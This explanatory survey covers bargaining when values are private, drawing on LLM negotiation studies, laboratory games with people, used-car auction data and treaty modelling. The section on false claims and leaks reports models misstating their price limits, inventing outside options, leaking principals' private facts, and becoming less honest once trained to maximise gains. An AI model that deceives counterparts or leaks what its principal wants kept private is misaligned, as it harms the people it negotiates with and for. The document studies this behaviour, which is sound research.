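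The models based their guesses about the partner's preferences partly on their own. In one test, an uninvolved model with its own table of points read a transcript. With the same transcript, it identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time if its table matched the partner's preferences, but only 51.6% of the time if its table reversed them.

When the researchers asked each model what its partner believed about it, the answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, but that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Two agents can therefore predict each other's beliefs fairly well even when those beliefs are wrong, and they might both calculate Nash's solution from the same mistaken numbers.

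Models did better in a study where less information was private. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a supplier and a buyer bargained over a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer had private information about demand, and the prompts gave both sides the payoff formulas and the prior odds. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 negotiations and obtained 95.4% of the possible gains before discounting for delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium, and the delay reduced the gains by between 21% and 34% of the possible total at the experiment's discount rates.

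Results also vary by model. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026) gave 13 models exercises adapted from business-school courses, with private utilities and outside options. In a job negotiation, pairs of GPT-5 agents obtained 96.0% of the possible joint gains, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80.0%, and pairs of business students 87.4%. Adding software that prompted the models to track the counterpart's likely preferences and plan each round raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90.3% and GPT-5 to 97.0%. When different models negotiated with each other, their deal rates ranged from 78.9% to 96.5%. Most models that couldn't complete such negotiations had been screened out, so an unselected group would probably do worse.

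### What changes when models know each other's values

To measure how much hiding preferences worsens the outcome, an experimenter has to run the same negotiation with and without that information, because high agreement rates under hidden preferences don't show the difference. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, usually pairing each model with a copy of itself.

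In one of their settings, two agents swap goods without money. Suppose Alder has two loads of steel and one of timber, while Birch has one load of steel and two of timber. A load of steel is worth 45 to Alder and 95 to Birch, and a load of timber is worth 55 to Alder and 5 to Birch. (These values are among the combinations in the experiment.)

| Alder gives | Birch gives | Alder's gain | Birch's gain | Total |
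|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 steel | 1 timber | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 steel | 2 timber | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| 1 steel | 2 timber | 65 | 85 | 150 |

If Alder knows only that Birch prefers steel, it takes a risk by asking for two loads of timber in return for one of steel, because Birch would refuse if steel were worth 60 to it and timber 40. If Alder knows Birch's exact values, it can see that Birch still gains from the uneven swap. Alder then gets more, but the total falls from 200 to 150. If the firms could pay each other, they could make the larger swap and Birch could compensate Alder.

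In one such market, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents swapped one load for one when each knew only its own values. They swapped two for two when each also knew the other's ranking of the goods, and one for two when each knew the other's exact values. Across all 90 markets, however, knowing the other's exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 and hurt some other models. The table gives the share of the possible gains that each model obtained.

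| Model | Knows the counterpart's ranking | Knows the counterpart's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

The models that lost were already close to the maximum when they knew only the rankings, so exact values could hardly help them find better trades. Good trades were harder to find with ten goods instead of two, and exact values helped nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's share rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Contracts with many terms may resemble the ten-good case more than the two-good case.

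Conversation can partly make up for not knowing the other agent's values. In a smaller test with six markets, Erdogan and colleagues let the agents exchange twelve messages instead of two. GPT-5.1's gains rose by 30.6 percentage points when each agent knew only its own values, but by 2.8 points when each also knew the other's exact values.

In another setting, a buyer and a seller bargained over one price. GPT-5.1 agents with four messages reached agreement 70% of the time if they knew only that a deal was possible, and 93.3% of the time if they knew each other's limits. But the average fairness score fell from about that of a 70–30 split to about that of a 94–6 split. The agent that spoke first also made the last offer, since the final message could only accept or refuse. Once it knew the other's limit, it could offer the other agent almost none of the gains. Knowing the limits therefore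 moved these agents away from Nash's solution, even though they could now calculate it. Other models used the information differently. With six messages, knowing the limits improved the combined measure of agreement and fairness for seven of the ten models.

Exact information reduced the gains from trade most in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Claude Opus 5.5's share of the possible gains fell from 94.6% to 64.1%, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. Sellers asked for more above their costs, and with most models buyers offered less, so many profitable trades failed. If a machine costs Alder 40 to give up and is worth 80 to Birch, and both know this, Alder might ask for 75 while Birch offers 45, so they don't trade. The same problem arises in Nash's demand game.

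Erdogan and colleagues asked a third copy of the model to act as a neutral mediator and propose the swap with the largest total gain, which the two agents could then accept or refuse. The mediator did best with exact values and came close to the maximum, whereas agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better when they knew only the rankings. However, the researchers gave the mediator the true values, so the agents had no chance to misreport them.

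### When only one side knows

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, compared cases in which both agents, one agent or neither knew the other's limit. The agents haggled over groceries for up to six rounds. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B.

At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every case, but the design made deals easy. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was always between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. An agent that didn't know the other's limit still knew the range it fell in. Both sides could therefore always accept $2.10, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) sets up the harder case, in which neither side knows whether any price would suit both.

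The less informed agent got the better deal. Claude Opus 4.7 buyers got 69% of the gains when only the seller knew both limits, and sellers got 64% when only the buyer knew both. All five models showed the same pattern, although Miceli-Barone and colleagues expected the informed side to benefit. They suggest that the informed agent gave way to the other's ambitious opening offers. Erdogan and colleagues also found cases in which an informed agent that moved second got less than its uninformed counterpart. An agent that learns its counterpart's rewards may therefore fail to use that knowledge to its advantage.

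### False claims and leaks

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to rate the agents' honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 2 meant an agent withheld information without lying, and a score of 1 meant it made misleading but technically true claims. When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and role. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed its lowest price was about a dollar higher than it was. GPT-5.2 was also one of the negotiators, so it was not an entirely independent judge.

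Among the models they highlight, Zhu and colleagues found lie rates from 11.3% for Grok 4 to 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Rates were often higher when the parties bargained only over price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, was 50.4% in price bargaining and 23.3% in negotiations with several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs or rival quotes are harder to check. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented outside options.

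So far, these lies seem to have gained the models little. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a model that always lied would get only about 3 percentage points more of the gains than an opponent that never lied. Lies also did not explain most of the waste that Li and colleagues found. Deals lost 19.5% of the joint value when the researchers told the models to be truthful and 21.6% when they allowed misrepresentation, a difference that could be due to chance.

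Training can make lying more profitable. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own gains from bargaining and not for lying. It got better prices, and its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. In one version, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. When the researchers trained both roles together, the agents closed fewer deals and their combined gains fell by up to 14% of the amount available.

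*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a measure that counts a false valuation only if it changes the outcome in the agent's favour. This is stricter than a judge's rating, which doesn't show whether a lie affected the deal.

Agents may also reveal what their principals want to hide. *MAGPIE* (2025) tests this in negotiations between several agents. In one version, the instructions list the private facts and the penalties for disclosing them. In the other, the agents must work out what is sensitive. Agents leaked private information, and the paper describes even the lower leakage rates as substantial where any disclosure could be harmful. A principal that withholds its reward function from a counterpart may therefore still disclose part of it through its own agent.

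### Real goods and separately written briefs

In most of these studies, the researchers wrote both agents' briefs and invented the valuations, but Anthropic's Project Deal used real people's preferences and real goods. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would buy or sell, their target prices and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The team turned each interview into a brief. No agent consulted the employee it represented before closing a deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, one of which determined who actually received the goods.

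Erdogan and colleagues report that the deals in that market were worth more than $4,000. Liang and Xu add that more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. But a price someone mentions in an interview may not be their true limit, so we can't tell from these figures what share of the possible gains the agents obtained.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which participants wrote and refined their agents' prompts themselves, and the agents held about 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu cite a later count of 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers, and say the results point to prompt strategy as a main influence on outcomes. These agents had separate principals, as Alder's and Birch's would, but the principals designed only the prompts, not the models.

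### Shared training and incomplete briefs

Two copies of the same model may agree more easily than separately built agents because they share expectations about what is fair or how long to hold out. Erdogan and colleagues therefore also tested all six pairings of four models from different developers. In the auctions, exact information reduced the gains for every pairing, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points, so this effect doesn't depend on negotiating with a copy.

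Liang and Xu found that expectations differ between developers' models. When copies of a model negotiated with each other, buyers got about 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When models from different developers negotiated, swapping the roles of buyer and seller changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points. But these models presumably learned from much of the same human writing, so they may have more in common than two agents that learned to bargain by trial and error in separate simulators.

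These differences also show that a brief is not a full reward function. The models had the same instructions and payoffs but bargained differently, so their training determined some of their behaviour. Some also failed to pursue the goals in their briefs. The weakest group in Liang and Xu's study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with none for the strongest group. If Birch read the brief of Alder's agent, it would know what Alder had asked for but could still misjudge which offers the agent would accept.

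The briefs also supply much of what real principals would have to work out. A company may not know what an earlier delivery date is worth to it, whereas these agents usually received an exact value for each term. The agents shared a correct description of the goods, the issues and the rules. Liang and Xu's buyer knew more about demand than the supplier did, but both sides started from the same odds. The experiments therefore test hidden rewards and private facts much more directly than they test conflicting models of the environment.

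## Laboratory bargaining between people with controlled information

The experiments with language models varied what each agent knew about the other's values. Economists' experiments with people have also varied whether each bargainer knew how much the other knew.

Experimenters can specify an artificial agent's payoffs, but they cannot directly observe how much a person values each outcome, so laboratory studies of bargaining had to solve this problem. Two students dividing $10, for example, may differ in how much they dislike risk, and Nash's solution depends on that difference.

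### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided the problem in 1979 with what they called a binary lottery game. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize. Each player has their own prize, and the two prizes can differ in size. A player who doesn't win their prize gets nothing. If the players fail to agree before time runs out, both get nothing.

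Attitudes to risk matter only when a person compares at least three outcomes, such as $10 for certain against a gamble between $20 and nothing. In this game each player has only two possible outcomes, the prize or nothing. The scale of utility is arbitrary, so the experimenter can set the utility of the prize at 1 and of nothing at 0 for both players. A player with 40 of the 100 tickets then has an expected utility of 0.4, however cautious that player is. Roth and Malouf (1982) explain in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* that changing the prizes only rescales the players' utility functions.

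Nash's solution therefore gives each player 50 tickets even if one prize is much larger. Whether the players know each other's prizes should also make no difference. Either way, both can see how many tickets each would get, so they have complete information in the sense the theory requires.

In the 1979 experiment, the players sat at separate terminals and exchanged messages without learning who their opponents were. Some knew both players' prizes, and others knew only their own. In two of the four games, the second player could receive at most 60 tickets. The table shows how many more tickets, on average, the first player received than the second.

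| Prizes (first player, second player) | Limit on second player | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60 tickets | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60 tickets | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When players knew only their own prizes, they divided the tickets almost equally, as Nash's solution predicts. When both knew that the prizes were unequal, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets. A lead of 50 tickets would have given both players the same expected money. The average leads were smaller, partly because pairs tended to settle near either equal tickets or equal expected money. The samples were small, with 11 pairs who knew both prizes and 8 who did not.

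Players who know both prizes can also make arguments that other players can't, which might have explained the difference. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) describes an experiment that tested this idea by stating prizes in chips. Some players knew how many chips the other player could win, but not what those chips were worth. They could make the same arguments about chips that the earlier players had made about money, yet they still divided the tickets about equally. Only information about money changed the agreements, which suggests that the players were applying an idea of fairness from outside the laboratory.

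An artificial agent that maximises Nash's product would ignore the prizes, while one trained to equalise money would respond to them as people did. The human result therefore doesn't predict what agents will do. Erdogan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 agents, which did the opposite of people and divided the gains less equally once they knew each other's limits.

### Knowing the prizes and knowing who knows them

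*The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) separated the effect of knowing a prize from the effect of common knowledge. One player in each pair had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and each always knew their own. Depending on the condition, neither player knew the other's prize, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or both did.

For half the pairs, the experimenters made it common knowledge which prizes each player knew. Both players read the same instructions, which stated what each would learn about the other's prize. For the other half, the instructions said only that a player might or might not learn the other's prize, so both players could know both prizes without either knowing that the other did.

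The table shows how often the players failed to agree. The rates come from *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides about these experiments.

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge who knew | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Both players knew both prizes in the two conditions of the bottom row, so this row compares common knowledge directly with mutual knowledge. Players failed to agree 17% of the time when each also knew that the other knew, and 26% of the time when they did not know this. *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) reports that the rates of 33% and 26% are significantly higher than those in the other conditions.

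Common knowledge reduced disagreements only when the $5 player knew something that gave them a reason to ask for more than half of the tickets. When the $5 player knew only their own prize, the players disagreed slightly more often if it was common knowledge who knew what. Across all four rows, the average disagreement rate is 17.5% with common knowledge and 21% without it.

The terms of the agreements depended mainly on what the $5 player knew. If that player didn't know the other player's prize, agreements clustered around 50 tickets each. If they did, agreements also clustered where the $20 player got 20 tickets and the $5 player got 80, which gives both an expected $4. Crawford reports that the $20 player then got fewer than 35 tickets on average, which is more than halfway from equal tickets to equal expected money.

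Every pair in the experiment had common knowledge of the possible divisions of tickets, and so of everything that Nash's solution uses. Only their knowledge of the prizes varied, which is irrelevant in his theory. The results therefore show that bargainers can fail to agree more often when they lack common knowledge of something they care about, but do not measure what happens when they lack common knowledge of the payoffs themselves. The instructions also did not tell players how likely the other was to be informed, so we cannot tell how close any pair came to the common p-belief that would support coordination in theory.

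### Why more information can prevent agreement

Players disagreed most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and neither could be sure what the other knew. The $5 player could explain that their prize was only a quarter of the other's and ask for 80 tickets. The $20 player couldn't check the claim and had good reason to doubt it. But the $5 player couldn't tell whether this doubt was honest, because a $20 player who knew the truth could gain by feigning it. Roth explains the 33% disagreement rate this way.

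Two agents that can make unverifiable claims also face this problem, since it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to human psychology. It resembles the suspicion that delays trade in Feinberg and Skrzypacz's model.

When it was not common knowledge who knew what, $5 players who knew both prizes got more tickets when they agreed but agreed less often. Roth found that the two effects cancelled out, so the players who caused these failures were not simply being stubborn. To illustrate, a player who gets 65 tickets per agreement and fails to agree 33% of the time averages about 44 tickets, while one who gets 50 and fails 8% of the time averages 46. Knowing the other player's prize gave the $5 players no overall advantage, but it made the $20 players worse off.

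Information can also make agreement harder by giving the parties more than one reasonable division to argue for. In Crawford's account, if the prizes are secret, an equal split of the tickets is the only fair division that players can identify. Once they know the prizes, they can also identify the division that equalises expected money, and each player prefers a different division.

A simplified version of the game shows how often they might clash. Suppose each player must finally insist on one of the two divisions without knowing what the other will do. The $20 player demands 50 or 20 tickets, and the $5 player demands 50 or 80. Only the demands for 50 and 80 are incompatible. In one equilibrium both players randomise:

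1. The $5 player demands 80 with a probability of 60%. The $20 player then expects 0.4 × 50 = 20 tickets from demanding 50, the same as from demanding 20.
2. The $20 player demands 50 with a probability of 37.5%. The $5 player then expects 0.625 × 80 = 50 tickets from demanding 80, the same as from demanding 50.
3. They clash with a probability of 0.6 × 0.375, or 22.5%.

In the four conditions where the $5 player knew both prizes, the actual rate averaged about 24%. Crawford attributes a similar explanation to Roth, but adds that a later, more comprehensive experiment produced evidence against it. The calculation also gives the same rate for all four conditions, so it cannot explain why common knowledge made a difference.

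When it was common knowledge that only the $20 players knew both prizes, they usually refused to reveal their own. Some seem to have understood the danger of giving the other side a second norm to appeal to. Many $5 players complained in their messages that the refusal was unfair, but most of them settled for half the tickets.

Roth and Schoumaker proposed that information affects bargaining by changing what each player expects the other to accept, and tested this by giving players different histories. One player in each pair had a $40 prize and the other a $10 prize, and both knew this. Each first played 15 games against a computer program that they believed was a person. In one group, these games accustomed the $10 players to receiving about 80% of the lottery tickets and the $40 players to about 20%. In another group, they accustomed both to half. The players then bargained with people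 from their own group and could see both players' recent results. Groups with different expectations continued to get different results, although the prizes and rules were the same.

This finding probably applies to artificial agents better than the particular norms do. Stastny and colleagues' LOLA agents also settled on different sites in different training runs of the same game.

Other experiments have found further drawbacks of information. In an ultimatum game, responders who know the total can see when an offer is small. *Social comparisons in ultimatum bargaining* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) found that telling responders the total made proposers offer more, but also made responders more likely to refuse. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) studied negotiations over several issues. More information increased agreement when there was little to gain, but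 it could also backfire by encouraging people to take more risks and make conflicting demands. Participants often traded the efficient set of issues even without information about individual ones, provided they could negotiate a deal on the whole bundle.

### When only one side knows the amount

In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) told only one of two players how much money there was to divide. A computer chose a whole number of dollars from 1 to 6, each with equal probability. The players then had ten seconds to agree on how much the uninformed player would get, by clicking on a scale that both could see. The informed player kept the rest. If they didn't agree, both got nothing. The 110 participants played 120 rounds with changing partners.

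The informed player has an incentive to act as if the amount were smaller. Suppose players split equally whatever amount the informed player's behaviour suggests. With $6 available, the informed player keeps $3 by behaving honestly, but $3.50 by acting as if there were only $5 and handing over $2.50. The player has no reason to pretend only if pretending leads to a deal at most six sevenths (3/3.5) as often as honesty does. The same reasoning applies to each smaller amount, so deals must fail more often as the amount falls to remove the incentive to pretend.

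Camerer and colleagues calculated two possible equilibria. In one, the players split every amount equally. In the other, which the researchers call efficient, the uninformed player gets half of any amount up to $4 and $2 of any larger amount. The informed player then gains nothing by pretending that $6 is $4, so bargaining doesn't need to fail when the amount is $4 or more. The table shows the predicted and observed rates of failure.

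| Amount | Equal-split equilibrium | Efficient equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| $2 | 57% | 40% | 52% |
| $3 | 43% | 20% | 46% |
| $4 | 29% | 0% | 31% |
| $5 | 14% | 0% | 27% |
| $6 | 0% | 0% | 19% |

Failures became less common as the amount rose, as the theory predicts, but the decline was less steep than in either equilibrium. The players lost about 32% of the available money, compared with about 10% in the efficient equilibrium and 24% in the equal-split one.

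The players could have avoided these losses despite the private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on efficient trade doesn't apply, since both players can always gain from a deal. If the uninformed player always accepted 50 cents, the informed player would have no reason to misrepresent the amount, and they could agree every time. But the uninformed player would then get only a twelfth of the largest amount. Bargaining failed because information was hidden and the uninformed player was unwilling to accept so little.

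When the amount was $4 or less, about half of all deals split the money equally. For $5 and $6, the most common payment to the uninformed player was $2, as in the efficient equilibrium, but about a fifth of deals were still equal splits. The informed player did well when the amount was large, keeping an average of $3.87 out of $6. When only $1 was available, the uninformed player got an average of 63 cents.

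During bargaining, informed players gradually raised their offers and uninformed players lowered their demands. More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds, and deals over larger amounts tended to come sooner. When the uninformed player's opening demand was a dollar higher, a deal was about 5 percentage points less likely. Camerer and colleagues also trained a statistical model on the early part of each round. It predicted failure as accurately from the players' behaviour as from the amount of money, and more accurately from both together. A human or artificial mediator could therefore anticipate some failures without knowing the players' private information.

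The argument that failures must rise as the amount falls assumes only that an informed party pursues its own gain and that the division depends on the amount, so it applies equally to artificial agents. The size of the losses is less likely to be the same for them, since it depends on how strongly people want an equal share and perhaps on having only ten seconds to agree.

### Shading bids when honesty pays best

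Camerer and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which both sides had private information. When people could talk or send messages, they usually reached more deals than theory predicts. When each could make only a single offer, they failed to agree more often, and the theory's main predictions held well. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit also covers bargaining with conversation, so if people who can talk exceed it, they must be more honest than self-interest would make them.

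People can also be less honest than is in their own interest. In *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, Parco and Murphy (2012) studied a buyer and a seller who each name one price and trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. When they trade, an outsider pays each of them a bonus equal to half the difference between their prices. The buyer in effect pays the seller's price and the seller receives the buyer's, as in the subsidised sale described earlier, so honesty is a dominant strategy. For example, a buyer who values the item at 120 but bids 100 gains nothing by bidding low if the seller asks for 60, and loses a profitable deal if the seller asks for 110.

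In an earlier experiment, Parco and Rapoport (2004) found that this bonus increased the number of agreements, but by much less than theory predicts, because people kept shading their bids. They wondered whether the participants had understood the rules. The original instructions described the price and the bonus separately, so participants had to do some algebra to see that shading was pointless.

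Parco and Murphy repeated the experiment with clearer instructions. They told 40 students directly that a player's bid affected that player's earnings only by affecting whether there was a deal. The students still shaded their bids over 50 rounds with the same values as in the earlier experiment.

Profitable collusion cannot explain the players' shading, because with the bonus, a buyer and seller who wanted to exploit the outsider would do the opposite. The buyer would bid as high as possible and the seller would ask for almost nothing. Parco and Murphy suggest that people may have a bias towards misrepresentation, which helps them in ordinary bargaining. A procedure that rewards honesty therefore may not produce it, even when the parties have read an accurate explanation.

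An agent trained by trial and error under these rules would start without this habit, and its rewards would favour honest bids. A language model might have learned the habit from human writing. Principals who rely on an incentive-compatible procedure would need to test whether their own agents and the other side's respond to its incentives.

### The same evidence and different forecasts

The players in these experiments shared a correct description of the game, even when they didn't know each other's prizes or the amount to be divided. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) studied people who had the same evidence but had to work out for themselves what would happen without a deal.

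Each pair read the same file on a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately predicted how much a judge who had read the file had awarded, and earned a small bonus if the prediction was close. The two then tried to settle, and delay cost them legal fees. If they failed, the judge's award determined the payment.

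Among participants who learned their role before reading the file, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,600 higher than defendants did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned their role after reading it, the two sides' predictions differed by about $6,900, and only 6% of pairs failed to settle.

All the participants had the same evidence and the bonus gave them a reason to predict accurately, but knowing their role while they read still pushed their forecasts apart. In Liang's model, people can draw different conclusions from the same data because they use different methods. Here each side also tended to expect the result that suited it, so the direction of the disagreement was predictable. As in Yildiz's example of a lawsuit, two such forecasts can leave no settlement that both sides prefer to a trial.

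Artificial agents need not share this bias, because a developer can train an environment model to predict accurately and keep it separate from the reward function. But the developer still chooses the data and the assumptions, usually knowing which side the agent will be on. Language models may be more prone to the bias, since they often receive the facts and their role together. Li and colleagues found a related mistake, in which a model's own preferences influenced its guesses about its partner's preferences. The experiment suggests that two firms could guard against the bias in their simulators by building the forecasts, or agreeing on a method for them, before either knows which result it will want.

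In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) found that people kept disagreeing even after they had received enough information to agree, and even when their disagreement was common knowledge. They gave information proper weight when they saw it directly, but discounted it when they had to infer it from others' actions. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that people are too sceptical of others' ability to make decisions. If so, a firm that wants to change its counterpart's forecast may do better to show its sales figures than to make a confident offer and hope that the other side infers them.

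## Field data and treaty negotiations that used a shared model

Experimenters decide what an agreement is worth to each player in the laboratory, but in real negotiations only the parties know this, so researchers have to infer it from what the parties offer and accept. Economists have used records of used-car sales to estimate how much bargainers lose when neither side knows what the car is worth to the other. A few treaty negotiations provide a different kind of evidence because the governments worked from a shared simulator.

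### Haggling over used cars

American car dealers buy much of their stock at wholesale auctions. The seller sets a secret minimum price, and dealers bid until only one is left. If the last bid is below the minimum, the auction house offers the highest bidder a chance to negotiate with the seller, usually by phone. The seller can accept the bid, walk away or make a counteroffer, and the two sides then take turns responding. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) analysed about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The phone records include every offer, even in negotiations that failed.

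Larsen estimated the buyers' values from the auctions. A dealer does best to keep bidding until the price reaches what the car is worth to it, so the auction ends at the second-highest bidder's value. For example, if every auction had two bidders and 36% of auctions ended above $6,000, then both bidders valued the car at more than $6,000 in 36% of cases. Any one bidder would therefore do so 60% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). Larsen did a more general version of this calculation.

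He estimated the sellers' values from their first response to the auction price. A seller who accepts a price values the car at no more than that price, and one who walks away values it at no less. A seller who makes a counteroffer reveals neither. For any price p, therefore,

share who accept p ≤ share who value the car at p or less ≤ 1 − share who walk away from p.

If 60% of sellers accept $6,000, 25% walk away and 15% make a counteroffer, between 60% and 75% of them value the car at $6,000 or less. The data don't identify the exact figure, so Larsen's results are ranges. The table shows these ranges for cars that dealers sold.

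| | Expected gain per negotiation | Negotiations that end in a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale takes place | $2,442 to $5,045 | 82% to 87% |
| Best procedure when values are private | $2,397 to $5,029 | 70% to 83% |
| Actual bargaining | $1,993 to $3,933 | 65% |

About 35% of negotiations failed, and in roughly half to two thirds of these the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The parties lost between 17% and 23% of the possible gains. When the sellers were large institutions, such as banks and rental companies, the loss was 12% to 20%.

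The second row of the table applies the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite derived for parties with private values. Larsen calculates that even the best procedure would lose between $9 and $59 per negotiation. Actual bargaining lost between $422 and $1,139, so at most about a seventh of that loss was unavoidable. The unavoidable loss is a far smaller share of the possible gains than the 16% in the earlier machine example, because most sellers valued their cars well below what buyers would pay. As in that example, the missed sales are the least valuable ones.

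The $9 to $59 a car is what would still be lost under an ideal procedure, and the dealers might have avoided much more of the loss than that if they had known each other's values. The ideal procedure relies on common knowledge of the odds, whereas the dealers only exchanged offers by telephone. To explain the rest of the loss, Larsen suggests that the dealers may have been playing an inefficient equilibrium, that alternating offers may be inefficient in any equilibrium, or that no practical procedure could match the ideal one. He adds that these causes "all have roots in incomplete information", and that many of them might disappear if both sides knew everything.

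Under a simpler procedure, in which the seller names one final price, the total gain would be between $2,344 and $4,999, nearly as much as under the best procedure. But the buyer's expected gain would fall from over $800 to between $474 and $649, and the seller would need to know the distribution of buyers' values to choose the price well.

The auction made these negotiations easier because it selected a buyer who valued the car highly. Larsen estimates that a seller bargaining with a randomly chosen bidder would lose 39% to 45% of the possible gains. This higher range may be more relevant to companies negotiating a joint project, since they usually haven't been matched by an auction, although such a project differs from a used car in most other ways.

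Larsen assumes that both sides see the same features of the car and differ only in how much they value it. If a buyer suspects an engine fault that the seller has ruled out, the method records this as a lower value, so the estimates can't separate conflicting preferences from conflicting models of the car. The estimates also hold fixed what each side expects if the negotiation fails. A seller can bring the car back another week, and a permanent change in the procedure would change the value of doing so.

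### Inferring values without knowing the rules

Larsen could use the auction prices because he knew how the auctions worked. In many negotiations an outsider doesn't know the rules. Larsen and Zhang (2016), in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Identification and Estimation*, which they revised in January 2026, show how to infer values in such cases. A buyer who values a good at v and takes action a expects to gain

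v × P(a) − T(a),

where P(a) is the probability of getting the good and T(a) the average payment, counting failed negotiations as zero. In effect, the buyer chooses from a menu of probabilities and payments. With enough records of similar negotiations, a researcher can calculate the menu without knowing what produced it.

Suppose the records show the following for three opening offers. (The numbers are illustrative.)

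| Opening offer | Probability of getting the car | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | $2,000 |
| Middle | 60% | $3,200 |
| High | 70% | $3,950 |

A buyer that chooses the middle offer instead of the low one pays $1,200 more for an extra 20% chance of getting the car, so the car is worth at least $6,000 to it. The buyer turns down a further 10% chance for another $750, so the car is worth at most $7,500. If the possible offers are continuous, the slope of the menu at the chosen offer gives the exact value.

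The method assumes that the parties' values are independent, that each party cares only about its expected gain, and that all the negotiations in the data come from the same equilibrium. The last assumption implies that buyers have correct beliefs about how sellers respond. If a buyer that values the car at $6,500 wrongly thinks that the low offer succeeds 55% of the time at an average price of $5,000, it will choose the low offer. The researcher would then conclude that the car is worth at most $6,000 to the buyer. The method can therefore recover hidden values, but only by assuming much of what bargainers need to know about each other.

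In simulations, the method performed well on a game in which a buyer and a seller each name one price. It did worse in first-price auctions than an existing method designed for them, and Larsen and Zhang recommend using existing methods when the game's rules are known. In *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, Larsen and Zhang (2021) applied the method to used-car auctions. They measured each side's bargaining power by comparing what it gained with what it would have gained by making a single final offer. On average, buyers and sellers had similar power, but sellers had much more if they were manufacturers or if many buyers were competing.

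### The seabed-mining model

The car dealers each kept their own view of what a sale was worth. In the United Nations negotiations on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, governments instead used the same computer model to discuss one part of the treaty. For that part, delegates had to decide how much an international authority would be paid by companies that hoped to mine the deep ocean floor for nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese.

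A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by J. D. Nyhart built the model. Doelling (1978), in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*, describes how it worked. A user entered figures such as the depth of the site, the distance to port and the price of nickel. The program calculated the equipment needed, the yearly costs and revenues, the taxes, and the return on investment. In the standard case, a company spent about $560 million before it earned anything. It then spent about $100 million a year to produce metals worth $258 million, for an annual return of 18.1%.

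The model was not obviously neutral. The research group had developed it for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the MIT Sea Grant (1984) report on later work acknowledges funding from the same agency and the US State Department. The mining companies had a motive to exaggerate their costs, since a less profitable industry could argue for lower payments. If they had persuaded the group to raise the capital cost by a quarter, the return would have fallen to 15.0%.

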